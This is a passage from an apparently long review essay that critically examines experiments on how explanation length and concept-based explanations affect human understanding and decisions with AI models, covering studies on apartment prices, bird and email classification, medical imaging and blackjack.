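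### When does a shorter list give better answers?

Even if long lists overload people, a shorter list could still lead to worse decisions, because each concept is also a piece of evidence. Miller's review has data on this trade-off. He measured people's judgements in bits, where one bit is enough to decide between two equally likely options. Listeners conveyed 2.5 bits about the pitch of a tone and 2.3 bits about its loudness when they judged each alone. When they judged both, they conveyed 3.1 bits in total, which is more than either judgement gave alone but less than the 4.8 bits that perfect addition would give.

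When tones varied in six ways, with five possible values for each, listeners conveyed 7.2 bits of information, enough to tell about 150 sounds apart. Miller concluded that adding variables increases the total capacity but lowers the accuracy on each one.

In another experiment he describes, which is closer to a concept list, listeners made a yes/no judgement about each of eight attributes of a tone. Perfect answers would convey eight bits, and the listeners' answers conveyed 6.9. If their errors were independent and spread evenly, they got only about 2% of the individual judgements wrong. Barker and colleagues cite his paper, among others, for the limits of human reasoning, but people in this experiment judged eight attributes of a sound with few mistakes. However, laboratory sounds are cleaner than photographs of birds.

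A toy calculation shows how the trade-off could work for concepts. It is an illustration and uses no experimental data. Suppose a reader has to choose between two species and judges each displayed concept separately. Every concept, if judged correctly, points to the right species, and if misjudged, to the wrong one. The concepts have equal weight, the errors are independent, and the reader goes with the majority. For an odd number of concepts $n$, each judged with accuracy $p$, the chance of a correct answer is:

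$$P(\text{correct}) = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

A reader who gets each of three concepts right 80% of the time will get all three right 51.2% of the time ($0.8^3$) and exactly two right 38.4% of the time ($3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2$). Either is enough for a majority, so the answer is correct 89.6% of the time.

| Concepts | Accuracy on each concept | Correct answers |
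|---|---|---|
| 3 | 80% | 89.6% |
| 9 | 65% | 82.8% |
| 9 | 70% | 90.1% |
| 9 | 75% | 95.1% |

If a reader judges each of three concepts with about 80% accuracy, nine concepts are better as long as accuracy on each stays at or above about 70%. With 33 concepts, about 61% would be enough. A shorter list is better only if accuracy per concept falls fast enough as the list grows.

The drop in recall that Ramaswamy and colleagues found can't be used directly in this formula, because recall doesn't count the absent concepts that people correctly left unticked.

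The assumption of independent errors favours long lists, but a blurred photograph can make someone misjudge the chest, throat and eyebrow together. If a reader always gets either all nine concepts right or all nine wrong, nine concepts at 75% accuracy give the correct answer only 75% of the time. Concepts can also repeat each other. Barker and colleagues point out that belly colour and wing colour are likely to be strongly correlated, so a model may need only one of them. The second colour then adds less evidence than the formula assumes, though it might still help a reader who misjudged the first.

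Longer lists can make readers less accurate if every concept gets equal weight. Suppose a reader judges three concepts with 80% accuracy, then gets six more that they can't recognise and have to guess. If all nine have an equal vote, the share of correct answers falls from 89.6% to 74.2%. If the reader leaves out the six guesses, it stays at 89.6%. The drop comes from weighting guesses the same as clear observations, so it would occur even with unlimited working memory. Removing the six unclear concepts would solve the problem, but a limit on length would do that only if it cut those six.

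## Do people understand and decide better with shorter explanations?

Only experiments can show how quickly readers lose accuracy as an explanation grows. Very few have varied the number of concepts, but several have varied the length of explanations made of rules or of input features, such as the number of bathrooms in an apartment. This evidence is indirect because readers don't need to check a bathroom count that comes from the listing, but they do need to notice when an AI gets a concept wrong, for example by missing a striped chest. The experiments can still show how much harder longer explanations are to use, and whether people who understand a model better also make better decisions with it.

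### What does extra length cost?

*How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018) tested decision sets, which are lists of if-then rules. The rules described the tastes of imaginary aliens, so that nobody could answer from prior knowledge. In one example, an alien is "sad" when it rains at the weekend, and a sad alien wants vegetables with candy or spices. Participants saw the rules, a few facts about an alien and a recommended meal, and judged whether the meal fitted the rules. Other participants did the same with symptoms and medicines.

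The researchers varied the number of lines, the number of newly defined terms (such as "sad") and how often the same condition recurred. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) used a similar set-up in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, with three kinds of question. People had to check a recommendation, work one out themselves (forward simulation), and say whether the answer would change if one fact about the alien changed.

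The table shows how much time each addition cost people who answered correctly. Each range covers the food and medicine versions.

| Added to the explanation | Narayanan and colleagues | Lage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| One line | 3.3 to 3.8 s | 1.0 to 1.2 s |
| One newly defined term | 4.6 to 8.4 s | 5.9 to 6.0 s |
| One repetition of a condition | 2.1 to 2.4 s | 0.9 to 1.9 s |

New terms slowed people most in both studies. Only one of the four estimates for repetition was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The time each added line took differed by a factor of three between two very similar experiments, so it would be unwise to treat any of these figures as a standard time per item.

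People were about 8 to 15 seconds faster when the rules spelled out a complicated condition each time than when they used a name for it, although both teams had expected names to save time. A name shortens the rule, but the reader has to find the definition and apply it to the rule. Similarly, merging several concepts under one unfamiliar label shortens the list but doesn't necessarily make it quicker to read.

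A newly defined term is more like "operational tone", a concept Bogani and colleagues used for fraudulent emails, than "striped chest", which most people understand without a definition. For concept explanations, these timings are therefore more a reason for caution about unfamiliar concepts than about many concepts.

The effects on accuracy are less clear. Lage and colleagues found no significant effect of any change to the explanation, and their estimates for extra lines are slightly positive. Narayanan and colleagues also concluded that accuracy changed little, but their table may show a larger effect. They label its accuracy figures as weights from a logistic regression, which would make the effect of each line tiny. However, a logistic regression could not have produced such precise estimates from about a thousand answers per experiment. The figures are consistent with an ordinary linear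 regression, in which each extra line would have lowered the share of correct answers by 1.2 percentage points for meals and 1.7 for medicines. On that reading, going from two lines to ten lowered accuracy by 9 to 14 percentage points.

On the same reading, each newly defined term raised accuracy by 2 to 4 points, although only the medicine result was significant after correction. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that some kinds of complexity make people think more slowly and carefully. If so, the additions that slowed people down the most did not cause the most mistakes.

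Both studies probably understate how often people get confused. The researchers told participants to put accuracy before speed, so difficulty would mostly have slowed them down. They also excluded people who failed the practice questions, which left 367 of 900 in the 2019 study. People who couldn't have followed a long list of rules were probably among the 533 excluded. On the other hand, the questions about new terms required people to use every term, while someone reading a list of concepts can skip the minor ones.

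People were mostly less satisfied with explanations that took them longer to use. On the five-point scale that Lage and colleagues used, rated difficulty rose by 0.4 points when explanations went from two lines to ten, and by 0.7 to 1.0 points when they went from one new term to five. In the 2018 study, which used a ten-point scale, each extra line lowered ratings by just under 0.2 points. Each new term lowered them by about the same amount for meals but had almost no effect for medicines. Lage and colleagues point out that workers on Mechanical Turk earn more per hour when they finish sooner, so they may dislike long explanations for that reason alone.

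The kind of question mattered at least as much as the length. People took 9 to 21 seconds longer to say whether an answer would change than to work out an answer, and they got more of these questions wrong. In the 2019 study, eight extra lines added about 8 to 9 seconds. An explanation that is short enough for one purpose may still be hard to use for another, such as judging whether a doubtful detection would change the label.

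### Two features or eight?

Following rules about aliens tests only understanding, because the rules are the only facts about the aliens. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) measured both understanding and decisions in the same people. Across four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices in one New York neighbourhood with the help of a model.

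In the first experiment, some people saw a model that used two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others saw one that used eight, including the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. Half of each group saw the model's weights (a "clear" model), and the other half saw only its predictions (a "black box"). Everyone saw all eight features of each apartment, and the two models gave the same rounded prediction for every apartment but one, so any difference between the groups came from how the model was presented.

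For each apartment, participants guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction and estimated the price themselves. The first ten apartments were typical, but the last two were unusual (one had a single bedroom and three bathrooms), and the models overpriced them.

People who saw the clear two-feature model were best at guessing its predictions, but on typical apartments they followed it no more closely than other people followed the eight-feature black box. Following it more closely would have improved their estimates, because the model's predictions were more accurate than people's own. The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a $50,000 difference between these groups, so it could have missed a smaller one.

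People said they were more confident in the clear two-feature model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but their estimates were no closer to its predictions. This difference in confidence did not reappear in the second experiment.

To tell people who moved towards the model from people who had agreed with it all along, the third experiment asked for an estimate $u_1$ before they met the model and another, $u_2$, after they saw its prediction $m$:

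$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{|u_2-u_1|}{|m-u_1|}$$

Someone who first estimates $1.0 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and settles on $1.2 million has moved halfway to the prediction, so the weight they gave the advice is 0.5. The weight people gave the advice did not differ significantly between the clear two-feature model and the eight-feature black box.

The results for large mistakes were more worrying. In three of the four experiments, people who could see the model's weights stayed closer to its inflated price for the apartment with three bathrooms.

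| Experiment | People | What was new | Did visible weights make the mistake harder to correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Yes |
| 2 | 750 | Prices cut to a tenth | Yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | Own estimates before meeting the model | No |
| 4 | 800 | Two-feature models only, and a warning about odd apartments for some people | Yes without the warning, no with it |

This finding is about the effect of showing the weights. The number of features did not seem to have a strong effect on whether people corrected the mistakes, so Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues dropped the eight-feature models from the fourth experiment.

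The best support for shorter explanations comes from an unplanned comparison. On typical apartments in the first two experiments, people with the clear eight-feature model were the worst at guessing its predictions. They also deviated most from those predictions and made the largest errors about the price. This group had the most information to process, so the result fits the idea that long explanations overload people.

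This result also has other possible explanations. The comparison pooled the other three groups, two of which saw no weights, so it mixes the effect of eight features with the effect of seeing weights. The eight-feature model also gave a negative weight to the total number of rooms, to compensate for its overlap with bedrooms and bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues note that people may have found this confusing or taken it for a mistake. If so, that one weight caused the result, and a list of seven sensible weights might not have.

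Short explanations can also look too simple. People with the two-feature model could see six facts that it did not use, and some may have trusted it less as a result. Someone who reads a short concept list beside a photograph can likewise see much that the list leaves out.

### Did too much information hide the mistake?

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that seeing the weights overwhelmed people, so they missed the strange layout. Their fourth experiment tested this by adding a message in red about the apartment's unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. With the message, people moved further from the inflated price, and seeing the weights no longer made a detectable difference.

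This account is doubtful because the clear model in that experiment had only two features, and two weights are well within every estimate of working memory capacity. If two numbers are enough to overload a reader, limiting an explanation to 6 or 32 concepts will not prevent overload.

Distraction seems more likely than overload. The weights draw attention to bathrooms and floor area, but the problem is the relation between bathrooms and bedrooms, and the two-feature model does not use bedrooms. The red message shows exactly where to look, so it would help a distracted reader as much as an overloaded one. A designer would have reason to cut the list if readers were overloaded, but would need to direct them back to the case itself if they were distracted.

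In the first two experiments, people's guess at the model's prediction was still on the screen when they gave their own estimates. Those who knew the weights had correctly guessed a very high price, while those with a black box had wrongly assumed that the model would allow for the odd layout and had guessed lower. If these guesses pulled people's own estimates towards them, then accurate guesses about the model directly worsened people's decisions. This can't fully explain the effect of visible weights, though, because the effect returned in the fourth experiment, where nobody had to guess the prediction.

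In the third experiment, people estimated the prices of all the apartments before they saw the model, and the harm from visible weights disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues therefore propose asking people for their own answer first and hiding a model's internals until someone asks to see them, neither of which involves a shorter explanation.

### Choosing between two models

People sometimes have to choose which model to use, as well as whether to accept a particular prediction. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (Dinu, Bigham and Kolter, 2020) tested the choice between models with 796 participants and models that predicted Airbnb prices. In each of ten comparisons, participants saw explanations of two models, one trained on New York listings and the other on Los Angeles listings, and chose the one they thought would be more accurate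 in the real world. The New York model was the right choice because the test used New York listings.

The explanations were bar charts showing between 1 and 19 of the most important features. Dinu and colleagues found no evidence that the number of features affected people's choices. They estimated the effect at 0.02 on the log-odds scale, with a 95% interval from −0.03 to 0.06. If this is the effect of one added feature, someone who is right half the time with one feature could be right anywhere from 37% to 75% of the time with 19, so the interval doesn't rule out a large effect.

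A bigger limitation is that the explanations barely helped at any length. Participants who saw made-up importance scores as a placebo were right 54.8% of the time, compared with 50.9% and 54.2% for real weights from two kinds of linear model. Only SHAP, a common method for dividing a prediction among its input features, did noticeably better, at 61.6%. When an explanation is little better than a placebo, changing its length is unlikely to affect decisions much.

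The result is still a useful check on the apartment experiments, which had similar participants and also involved the price of accommodation. In those experiments, people were better at predicting a model that used few features, but here having few features did not help people judge which model was better. Dinu and colleagues question whether the ability to simulate a model is a good measure of interpretability.

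### Extra detail in medical decisions

More recent studies have tried richer explanations on medical tasks. *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy* (2024) describes an experiment in which 28 clinicians, most of them radiologists, classified ultrasound images of breast tissue as healthy, benign or malignant. They judged ten images alone and then ten at each of four levels of AI support. The table's coefficients compare each level with the AI's label alone, which gave an accuracy of 73.6%.

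| What the AI showed | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Label and probabilities | +0.5 points |
| Label, probabilities and tumour location | −7.3 points |
| All of these, with areas of high and low confidence | −6.8 points |

Clinicians did better with any of these versions than on their own. They spent over 50% more time per image with the most detailed version than with the label alone, and they rated it harder to understand.

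Accuracy did not fall steadily as detail increased, so this is not a clear case for brevity. Adding probabilities did not lower accuracy, and adding confidence areas did not lower it further once the location was shown. If the drop is real, the marked location may explain it better than the total amount of information. But the drop may not be real. Seven points is less than one image in ten per clinician. Everyone also went through the levels in the same order, so tiredness or a difference in difficulty between the sets of images could have produced it.

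Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, report how demanding and stressful the same clinicians found each level. The clinicians rated all three richer versions slightly less mentally demanding than the label alone, but the differences were not significant. Stress rose significantly only when the AI added the tumour's location. The paper's discussion says that the most detailed version increased mental demand, but its table does not support this. The clinicians' accuracy fell without any sign that they found the task more demanding, although one question on a five-point scale could easily miss a change in cognitive load.

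They also argue that high confidence scores led clinicians to rely too much on the AI. Their table lists a 1.5-point drop in accuracy with high scores as significant and an 8.7-point drop with low scores as not significant. The two estimates are about equally precise for every other outcome in the table, so two of these figures were probably swapped. If so, it is unclear whether accuracy fell with high scores or with low ones.

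*Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025) tried to measure the load of an explanation directly. In the study, 108 people chose which of two meals would be better for someone with type 2 diabetes. For each of 20 pairs, they first chose alone, then saw the AI's choice, and then saw one of six aids, with 18 people assigned to each aid. The researchers gave every aid a score for "explanation information load", based on the logarithm of how much it contained, such as the length of a text or the number of bars in a chart.

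| Aid | Load score |
|---|---|
| Confidence levels for the AI and the user | 0.602 |
| Chart of past performance | 0.602 |
| Users rate their own and the AI's confidence | 1.204 |
| Written explanation | 1.520 |
| Food items marked and labelled in the photographs | 1.749 |
| Questions from the AI | 1.965 |

The score is logarithmic, so it rises slowly with length. The published values match base-10 logarithms, so a written explanation twice as long would score 0.3 higher. The score also does not measure whether the content is clear or relevant.

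Chen and colleagues conclude that an explanation works best when it has a manageable load and gives clear reasons. Their results offer little support for the claim about load. Showing confidence levels improved accuracy with a p-value of 0.004, the chance of a difference at least this large if the aid had no effect. The performance chart has the same load, but its p-value was 0.092, above the usual threshold of 0.05 for statistical significance.

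For the labelled photographs, the results section reports a significant improvement (p = 0.018) in one passage and no improvement (p = 0.673) in another. One of these p-values presumably belongs to the written explanation. According to the abstract and discussion, text helped and pictures did not, which suggests that 0.018 is the figure for text. But the passage with 0.673 also gives a load of 1.520, which is the score for text, and this suggests that 0.673 is the figure for text instead. The tables don't resolve this because they contain no p-values for accuracy. (The 0.776 listed for the photographs is for engagement, measured by how answers changed between stages.) It is therefore unclear which of these two explanations improved decisions, if either did.

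Even the clearest result, for confidence levels, has a flaw. The language model GPT-4o estimated each user's confidence level as how likely they were to pick the correct meal, and its prompt included the correct answer. A low figure could therefore hint that the user should switch to the other meal, and people might have improved by following the hint without understanding the AI any better.

### Why can people predict a model but decide no better with it?

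The one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms shows that a person can simulate the model perfectly and still estimate the price badly, by repeating the model's mistake. The clear two-feature model adds $350,000 for each bathroom, so it values this apartment at $700,000 more than the same apartment with one bathroom. Someone who has learned the weights can predict that difference exactly, but the weights don't show whether a buyer would pay that much for two more bathrooms in a one-bedroom apartment.

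Learning the weights may even make it harder to see the model's mistake. In a pilot for the third experiment, people with the clear two-feature model gave estimates closer to the model's prediction even before they saw it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that these people had learned the weights from earlier apartments and used them in their own estimates. This helps when the model is more accurate than they are, as it was on typical apartments, but it makes them less useful as an independent check on the model when an apartment is unusual.

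Understanding a model improves people's decisions mainly when it helps them tell which answers to reject, and they often fail to do this. In the diabetes study, the AI was right 77.5% of the time, while participants were right 64.6% of the time alone and 67.5% after seeing its choice. When they initially disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer in 42% of the cases where it was right and 46% of the cases where it was wrong. They could have gained ten points by accepting every suggestion, but to do better than that they would have needed to recognise the AI's mistakes.

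Knowing when an AI fails is different from being able to predict its answers, and some evidence suggests that it does improve decisions. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) introduces a game in which players use advice from an AI called Marvin to decide whether objects are defective. Players can't judge the objects themselves, so they either accept Marvin's answer, which earns 4 cents if it is right and loses 16 cents if it is wrong, or have the answer computed for them, which earns nothing.

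Marvin is initially right 80% of the time, so accepting everything earns nothing on average:

$$0.8 \times 4 - 0.2 \times 16 = 0$$

A player who knows exactly when Marvin fails can accept only the correct answers and earn 3.2 cents per object on average. All the profit comes from learning the failure condition, for example that Marvin is wrong about blue squares. In the fuller version of the paper, Bansal and colleagues found that people learned this condition more easily when it had fewer terms and when Marvin failed every time the condition was met.

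This is evidence for simplicity in the AI's pattern of failure. Nobody in the game saw an explanation, and a short list of concepts doesn't make an AI's mistakes more regular. Users could find a model's failures impossible to anticipate even if it uses only three clear concepts, and a model that uses fifty might fail only on blurred photographs.

The same game shows that it also matters whether people can still rely on what they have learned, even when the number of terms is the same. Halfway through, some players received an update that made Marvin right 85% of the time and changed the failure condition from two terms to three. When the new condition only narrowed the old one, for example from blue squares to small blue squares, teams scored higher. When it introduced new kinds of failure, they scored lower than teams whose AI had not improved.

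Explanations can teach this kind of understanding too. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) describes a study in which people defended a base in the video game StarCraft 2 and could choose when to use an AI helper, which was useful in some situations and harmful in others. Between games, participants could study replays that showed the AI's predictions of its own performance and the factors that had led to each of its actions. Afterwards, they were better at telling when the AI would do well, and the human-AI teams performed better.

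The study did not compare explanations of different lengths, so it can't show whether a shorter one would have worked as well. An earlier, more complicated version of the game had limited success. Explaining the AI's behaviour in that version would have taken more material than someone with no background in AI could absorb in about an hour.

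## Do concept explanations improve the decisions of human-AI teams?

Few experiments have shown people a model's concepts and then scored their decisions. The largest come from Bogani and colleagues, who tested 363 people on phishing emails and 342 on sparrows. In both tasks, people who saw the model's concepts did slightly better than people who saw only its label, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

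### Six concepts and four kinds of help

Each participant classified ten items, which were either emails (legitimate or fraudulent) or photographs of sparrows (Le Conte's or Savannah). The model classified eight of the ten correctly, and participants got no feedback on their answers during the task. The four groups ranged from people working alone to people who could edit the model's six concepts.

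| Help from the model | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Label only | 81% | 79% |
| Label and fixed concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and editable concepts | 83% | 83% |

For emails, all three groups with AI help did significantly better than people working alone. For sparrows, only the two groups with concepts did (p = 0.016 and 0.005, compared with 0.512 for the label alone). However, the concept groups did not differ significantly from the label-only group in either task, so the sparrow result does not show that the concepts made the difference.

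The odds ratios that Bogani and colleagues report suggest that they could have missed a useful benefit from adding concepts to the label, especially for sparrows. Without correction for multiple comparisons, the 95% intervals run from about 2 points worse to 6 points better for emails, and from about 2 points worse to 10 points better for sparrows.

Anyone who accepted every one of the model's labels would have scored 80%, so the best groups beat the model by only three points. They also beat people working alone.

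### What happened when the model was wrong?

On the emails that the model misclassified, people with fixed concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the label (p = 0.047). The model misclassified only two emails in ten, so this 13-point gain adds less than three points to the overall score.

This is the best evidence in either study that seeing concepts helps people catch a model's mistakes, but it is fragile because the p-value is close to the threshold and the result depends on only six misclassified emails. People with editable concepts also saw the same information, yet did not do significantly better than the label-only group on these emails.

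The results for sparrows were different. When the model was right, people working alone scored 74%, people with the label 85%, and people with concepts 89% or 90%. When it was wrong, people with editable concepts scored 60%. The published averages imply roughly 69% for people working alone, 55% with the label and 50% with fixed concepts, though rounding could shift these estimates by a few points. The study used only four misclassified photographs, and none of the differences on them was significant. The small advantage of the group with fixed concepts came from the photographs that the model got right, and nothing here suggests that fixed concepts helped people notice a misidentified sparrow.

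The instructions may explain part of this advantage. Everyone saw three example photographs of each species, but only the concept groups read a guide to the six features, with pictures of where to look and a note on which species each feature suggests. Someone who has learned from the guide that Savannah sparrows have striped chests can use that knowledge without looking at what the model detected. Separating the two effects would have required another group that read the guide and saw the label but not the detected concepts. If that group had done just as well, the guide would have been enough to produce the advantage without the detected concepts.

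### How do real users intervene?

Real users did not change most of the wrong concepts, unlike the perfect user that Koh and colleagues simulated, but they changed wrong concepts more often than correct ones.

| | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong concepts that people changed | 22% | 33% |
| Correct concepts that people changed | 9% | 5% |
| People who never changed a concept | 36% | 35% |
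| Accuracy on items where people changed a concept | 82% | 88% |
| Accuracy on other items | 83% | 79% |

The difference in accuracy between the last two rows is significant for sparrows but not for emails. Bogani and colleagues suggest that clear concepts matter, and the email concepts were less clear. However, users also had much less to gain by correcting email concepts. When the researchers gave each model the correct concept values, the email model's accuracy on the test emails rose only from 92.3% to 93%, while the sparrow model's rose from 81.4% to 100% on its 59 test photographs.

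The strongest result for interventions excludes the 30 people who could edit the sparrow concepts but never did. The rest of that group scored 86%, significantly more than the label-only group (p = 0.049). But this compares the more active two-thirds of one group with everyone in the other, including people who would not have edited any concepts if given the chance.

Bogani and colleagues acknowledge this self-selection problem but argue that it is unlikely to explain the whole result, because leaving out inactive users did not produce a comparable improvement for emails. Their supplementary tables make this argument less convincing. Leaving out inactive users raised the odds of a correct answer, relative to the label-only group, from 1.15 to 1.41 for emails and from 1.39 to 1.89 for sparrows. On a log scale, the rise for emails is about two-thirds as large as the rise for sparrows, even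 though correcting email concepts could hardly improve the model. One would expect this pattern if active users were simply more careful.

They also attribute the improvement mainly to the sparrows that the model got wrong, but the ones it got right contributed more to the overall score (about 1.6 points, compared with about 1.0). Accuracy rose from 60% to 65% on the sparrows that the model got wrong and only from 89% to 91% on the ones it got right, but there were four times as many of those.

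Exclusions may also have hidden some of the benefit of concepts. In the sparrow study, the researchers excluded 196 people who failed an attention check. Of these, 130 were working alone, 38 saw only the label, 19 had fixed concepts and 9 had editable ones. If inattentive people are also less accurate, the exclusions raised the scores of the groups with less help. Limiting the analysis to the first 400 recruits, who were assigned entirely at random, did not change the results, but it doesn't solve this problem because the attention checks had filtered those people too.

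### When should concepts help?

Bogani and colleagues conclude that CBMs are more likely to help when people find the task difficult, when the concepts are easy to identify and when users actively change them. These conditions are plausible, but the evidence for the first two comes from comparing a task about emails with one about sparrows, which differ in several ways at once.

People were less confident about sparrows than emails, giving the highest possible confidence rating for 12% of their sparrow answers and 25% of their email answers, although their accuracy without help was similar (73% and 76%). The sparrow concepts were also clearer. Two of the researchers, annotating the items independently, agreed on 90% of the sparrow concepts and 74% of the email concepts. The sparrow task used photographs and the email task used text, and correcting the concepts could greatly improve only the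 sparrow model.

Any of these differences could explain why interventions seemed more useful for sparrows. Testing the conditions separately would require, for example, an unfamiliar task with vague concepts and a familiar task with clear ones. The results also don't fit the conditions perfectly, since the task where fixed concepts helped people resist the model's mistakes was the email task, which was familiar and had vaguer concepts.

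Both tasks probably favoured concepts more than ordinary use would. The researchers removed the senders' addresses from the emails, because a suspicious address is a strong clue and the model's concepts did not cover it. In a real inbox, many people would look at the address and ignore the concepts. The researchers also chose bird photographs that showed all the relevant body parts.

### Skin lesions and blackjack

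Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, tested CBMs with 12 people with expertise in dermatology and 104 people who played blackjack. The dermatology participants classified ten photographs as showing either a melanoma or a seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. The model used 22 concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale", and users could adjust each one with a slider. Based on the study behind the 32-concept recommendation, the researchers put the concepts in a scrollable list so that people would see fewer at first.

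The model was right about 70% of these photographs, and the experts were right about 78.3% with its help. This doesn't show that the concepts helped, because every expert saw them and none worked without the AI, so the experts might have scored 78% on their own. The seven who intervened did about as well as the five who did not (78.6% and 78.0%).

The blackjack study had better comparisons, but only 13 people in each of its eight groups. Players got advice from either an accurate or a less accurate model, and a move counted as correct if it matched a standard strategy guide. In their first game, without AI, players chose the correct move 74.4% of the time. The table leaves out the groups that also saw heatmaps.

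| | Accurate model | Less accurate model |
|---|---|---|
| The model alone, on test data | 98.9% | 81.3% |
| Players with the label only | 84.6% | 78.1% |
| Players with fixed concepts | 91.0% | 81.4% |
| Players with editable concepts who used them | 83.8% | 84.3% |
| Players with editable concepts who did not | 86.6% | 75.7% |

Players with fixed concepts did better than players with only the label (p = 0.042). This is the most direct evidence that concepts can improve decisions more than the label alone does. However, Furby and colleagues used a one-tailed test, which can detect only an improvement. A two-tailed test would double the p-value to 0.084, above the usual 0.05 threshold.

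With the accurate model, every group would probably have done better by copying its advice. Concepts seem to have helped by making players more willing to follow a model that was almost always right. With the less accurate model, players with fixed concepts only matched the model's accuracy. Players who intervened did slightly better than the model, but they were a small, self-selected group.

In their discussion of trust, Furby and colleagues compare how often players agreed with the models to how accurately the models detected concepts (99.8% and 96.4%). The models' advice was less accurate, at 98.9% and 81.3%. The difference matters for the less accurate model. Players followed its advice 74.6% of the time, which is about 7 points below the accuracy of that advice, rather than the 22 points the paper's comparison suggests.

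### Why didn't interventions help more?

Of the 52 blackjack players who could intervene, 23 did. They were not significantly more accurate than the 29 who did not (p = 0.195), or than the groups without sliders (p = 0.27). In the dermatology study and with the less accurate blackjack model, interventions mostly made the concept values more accurate, but they noticeably improved the labels only with the less accurate blackjack model.

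Furby and colleagues suggest that the models give concepts different weights than people do. Many users may also not have been trying to correct anything. In 160 of the 243 blackjack interventions, players moved a slider to an intermediate position or changed the same concept more than once, which the researchers interpret as uncertainty or exploration. A player testing what the model would do if the dealer had a ten may leave the model with a value they don't believe. Koh and colleagues' test treats every intervention as a correction, so it is a poor measure of what such users get from the model.

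Interventions also make it harder to measure trust, because players could change the model's label to match their own opinion and then count as agreeing with it. On moves where they intervened, players agreed with the model's first label 76.7% of the time, and with at least one of its labels, from before or after the changes, 86.7% of the time. On other moves, they agreed with the model 77.1% of the time.

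*Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look* (2024) describes a similar problem with a bird classifier that lets users choose which parts of a photograph it compares. According to Furby and colleagues, people were right 72.68% of the time when they could guide the model and 73.57% when they could not. In one example, a user's choice changed the correct label, "Rufous Hummingbird", to "Anna Hummingbird", which made the original look doubtful. In another, the model labelled a chipping sparrow as a Baird, clay-colored, vesper and finally Savannah sparrow as the user tried different parts, but never correctly. A label that changes easily may show that the model is unsure, but it doesn't show which answer is right.

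### What if the explanation is wrong?

In *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2023) asked 136 people to identify 12 birds, first alone and then with an AI that was right about six of them. Some people saw a sentence describing visible features, such as a yellow belly and a grey head, which is close to a short list of concepts. Others saw three photographs that the AI treated as similar. Half the explanations were incorrect, and the AI was right equally often with correct and incorrect explanations.

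The 83 participants who knew birds well improved their accuracy from 48.2% to 56.9% with sentences and from 45.8% to 55.4% with photographs. The 53 non-experts identified only 6% to 8% of birds alone, so they depended heavily on the AI.

| Non-experts' accuracy with the AI | Correct explanations | Incorrect explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences about features | 48.8% | 42.9% |
| Similar photographs | 49.3% | 36.7% |

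Incorrect explanations seem to have made non-experts' decisions worse, but Morrison and colleagues report no significance test for the differences in accuracy. They did test how often people who were wrong at first switched to the AI's correct answer. Incorrect photographs made non-experts significantly less likely to switch. Incorrect sentences, which resemble a concept list, made almost no difference, so the evidence that incorrect explanations do harm is weaker for that format.

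A correct explanation can also mislead, since "correct" in this study meant that the explanation fitted the species the AI had named, even if that was the wrong species. When the AI was wrong, experts who had initially been right kept their answer 57% of the time if the similar photographs did not fit the AI's answer, but only 29% if they did. An explanation that clearly contradicts the label can serve as a warning. A CBM that misses a sparrow's stripes may give no such warning, because the concepts it shows can fit the wrong species.

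In *Imperfections of XAI*, also with 136 participants, Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues (2025) again report that incorrect explanations affected reliance and team performance, and that the effects of different explanation formats depend partly on people's cognitive style, such as whether they prefer words or pictures.

Bogani and colleagues examined how wrong concepts affected people's answers on sparrow photographs that the model had labelled correctly. Each additional wrong concept multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 0.72 when people could not edit the concepts and by 1.21 when they could. Neither effect was significant alone, but the difference between them was (p = 0.042). This suggests that visible mistakes can make people reject a correct label, and that being able to fix the mistakes may prevent this. The analysis was exploratory, and no photograph had more than two wrong concepts.

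If people do react this way, longer lists could harm decisions even if nobody is overloaded, because they give the model more chances to make a visible mistake. If a model gets 3% of its concepts wrong, as Koh and colleagues' bird models did, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong concept among $n$ is:

$$1 - 0.97^n$$

This is about 17% for six concepts and 49% for 22. Shortening the list could reduce the number of visible mistakes, but improving the detector would do so without removing information.

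People may tolerate a few errors in an explanation. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, 200 people learned to predict a simulated AI's outputs from highlighted parts of a graph, and the correctness of the highlighting varied. People did worse when it was 70% or 55% correct than when it was fully correct, but the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. The study tested only how well people could predict the AI (forward simulation), not whether they made better decisions with it.

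### Has anyone compared long and short concept lists?

*State2Explanation* (Das, Chernova and Kim, 2023) compared full and shortened concept explanations, but in games rather than classification. Participants played three scored games alone, watched an expert AI explain its moves, and then played three more games alone. The study measured how much their scores improved, so it shows what people learned from the explanations, not how well they decided with an AI's help.

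In Lunar Lander, players fire a spacecraft's engines to land it safely. A full explanation could list four effects of firing the left engine: it moves the craft towards the centre, slows it down, reduces its tilt and saves main fuel. The researchers shortened such explanations in two ways. Filtering kept only the concepts that mattered most at that moment, such as position and tilt. Grouping replaced repeated explanations with a single message covering several moves, such as alternating the engines for the next four steps to reduce tilt.

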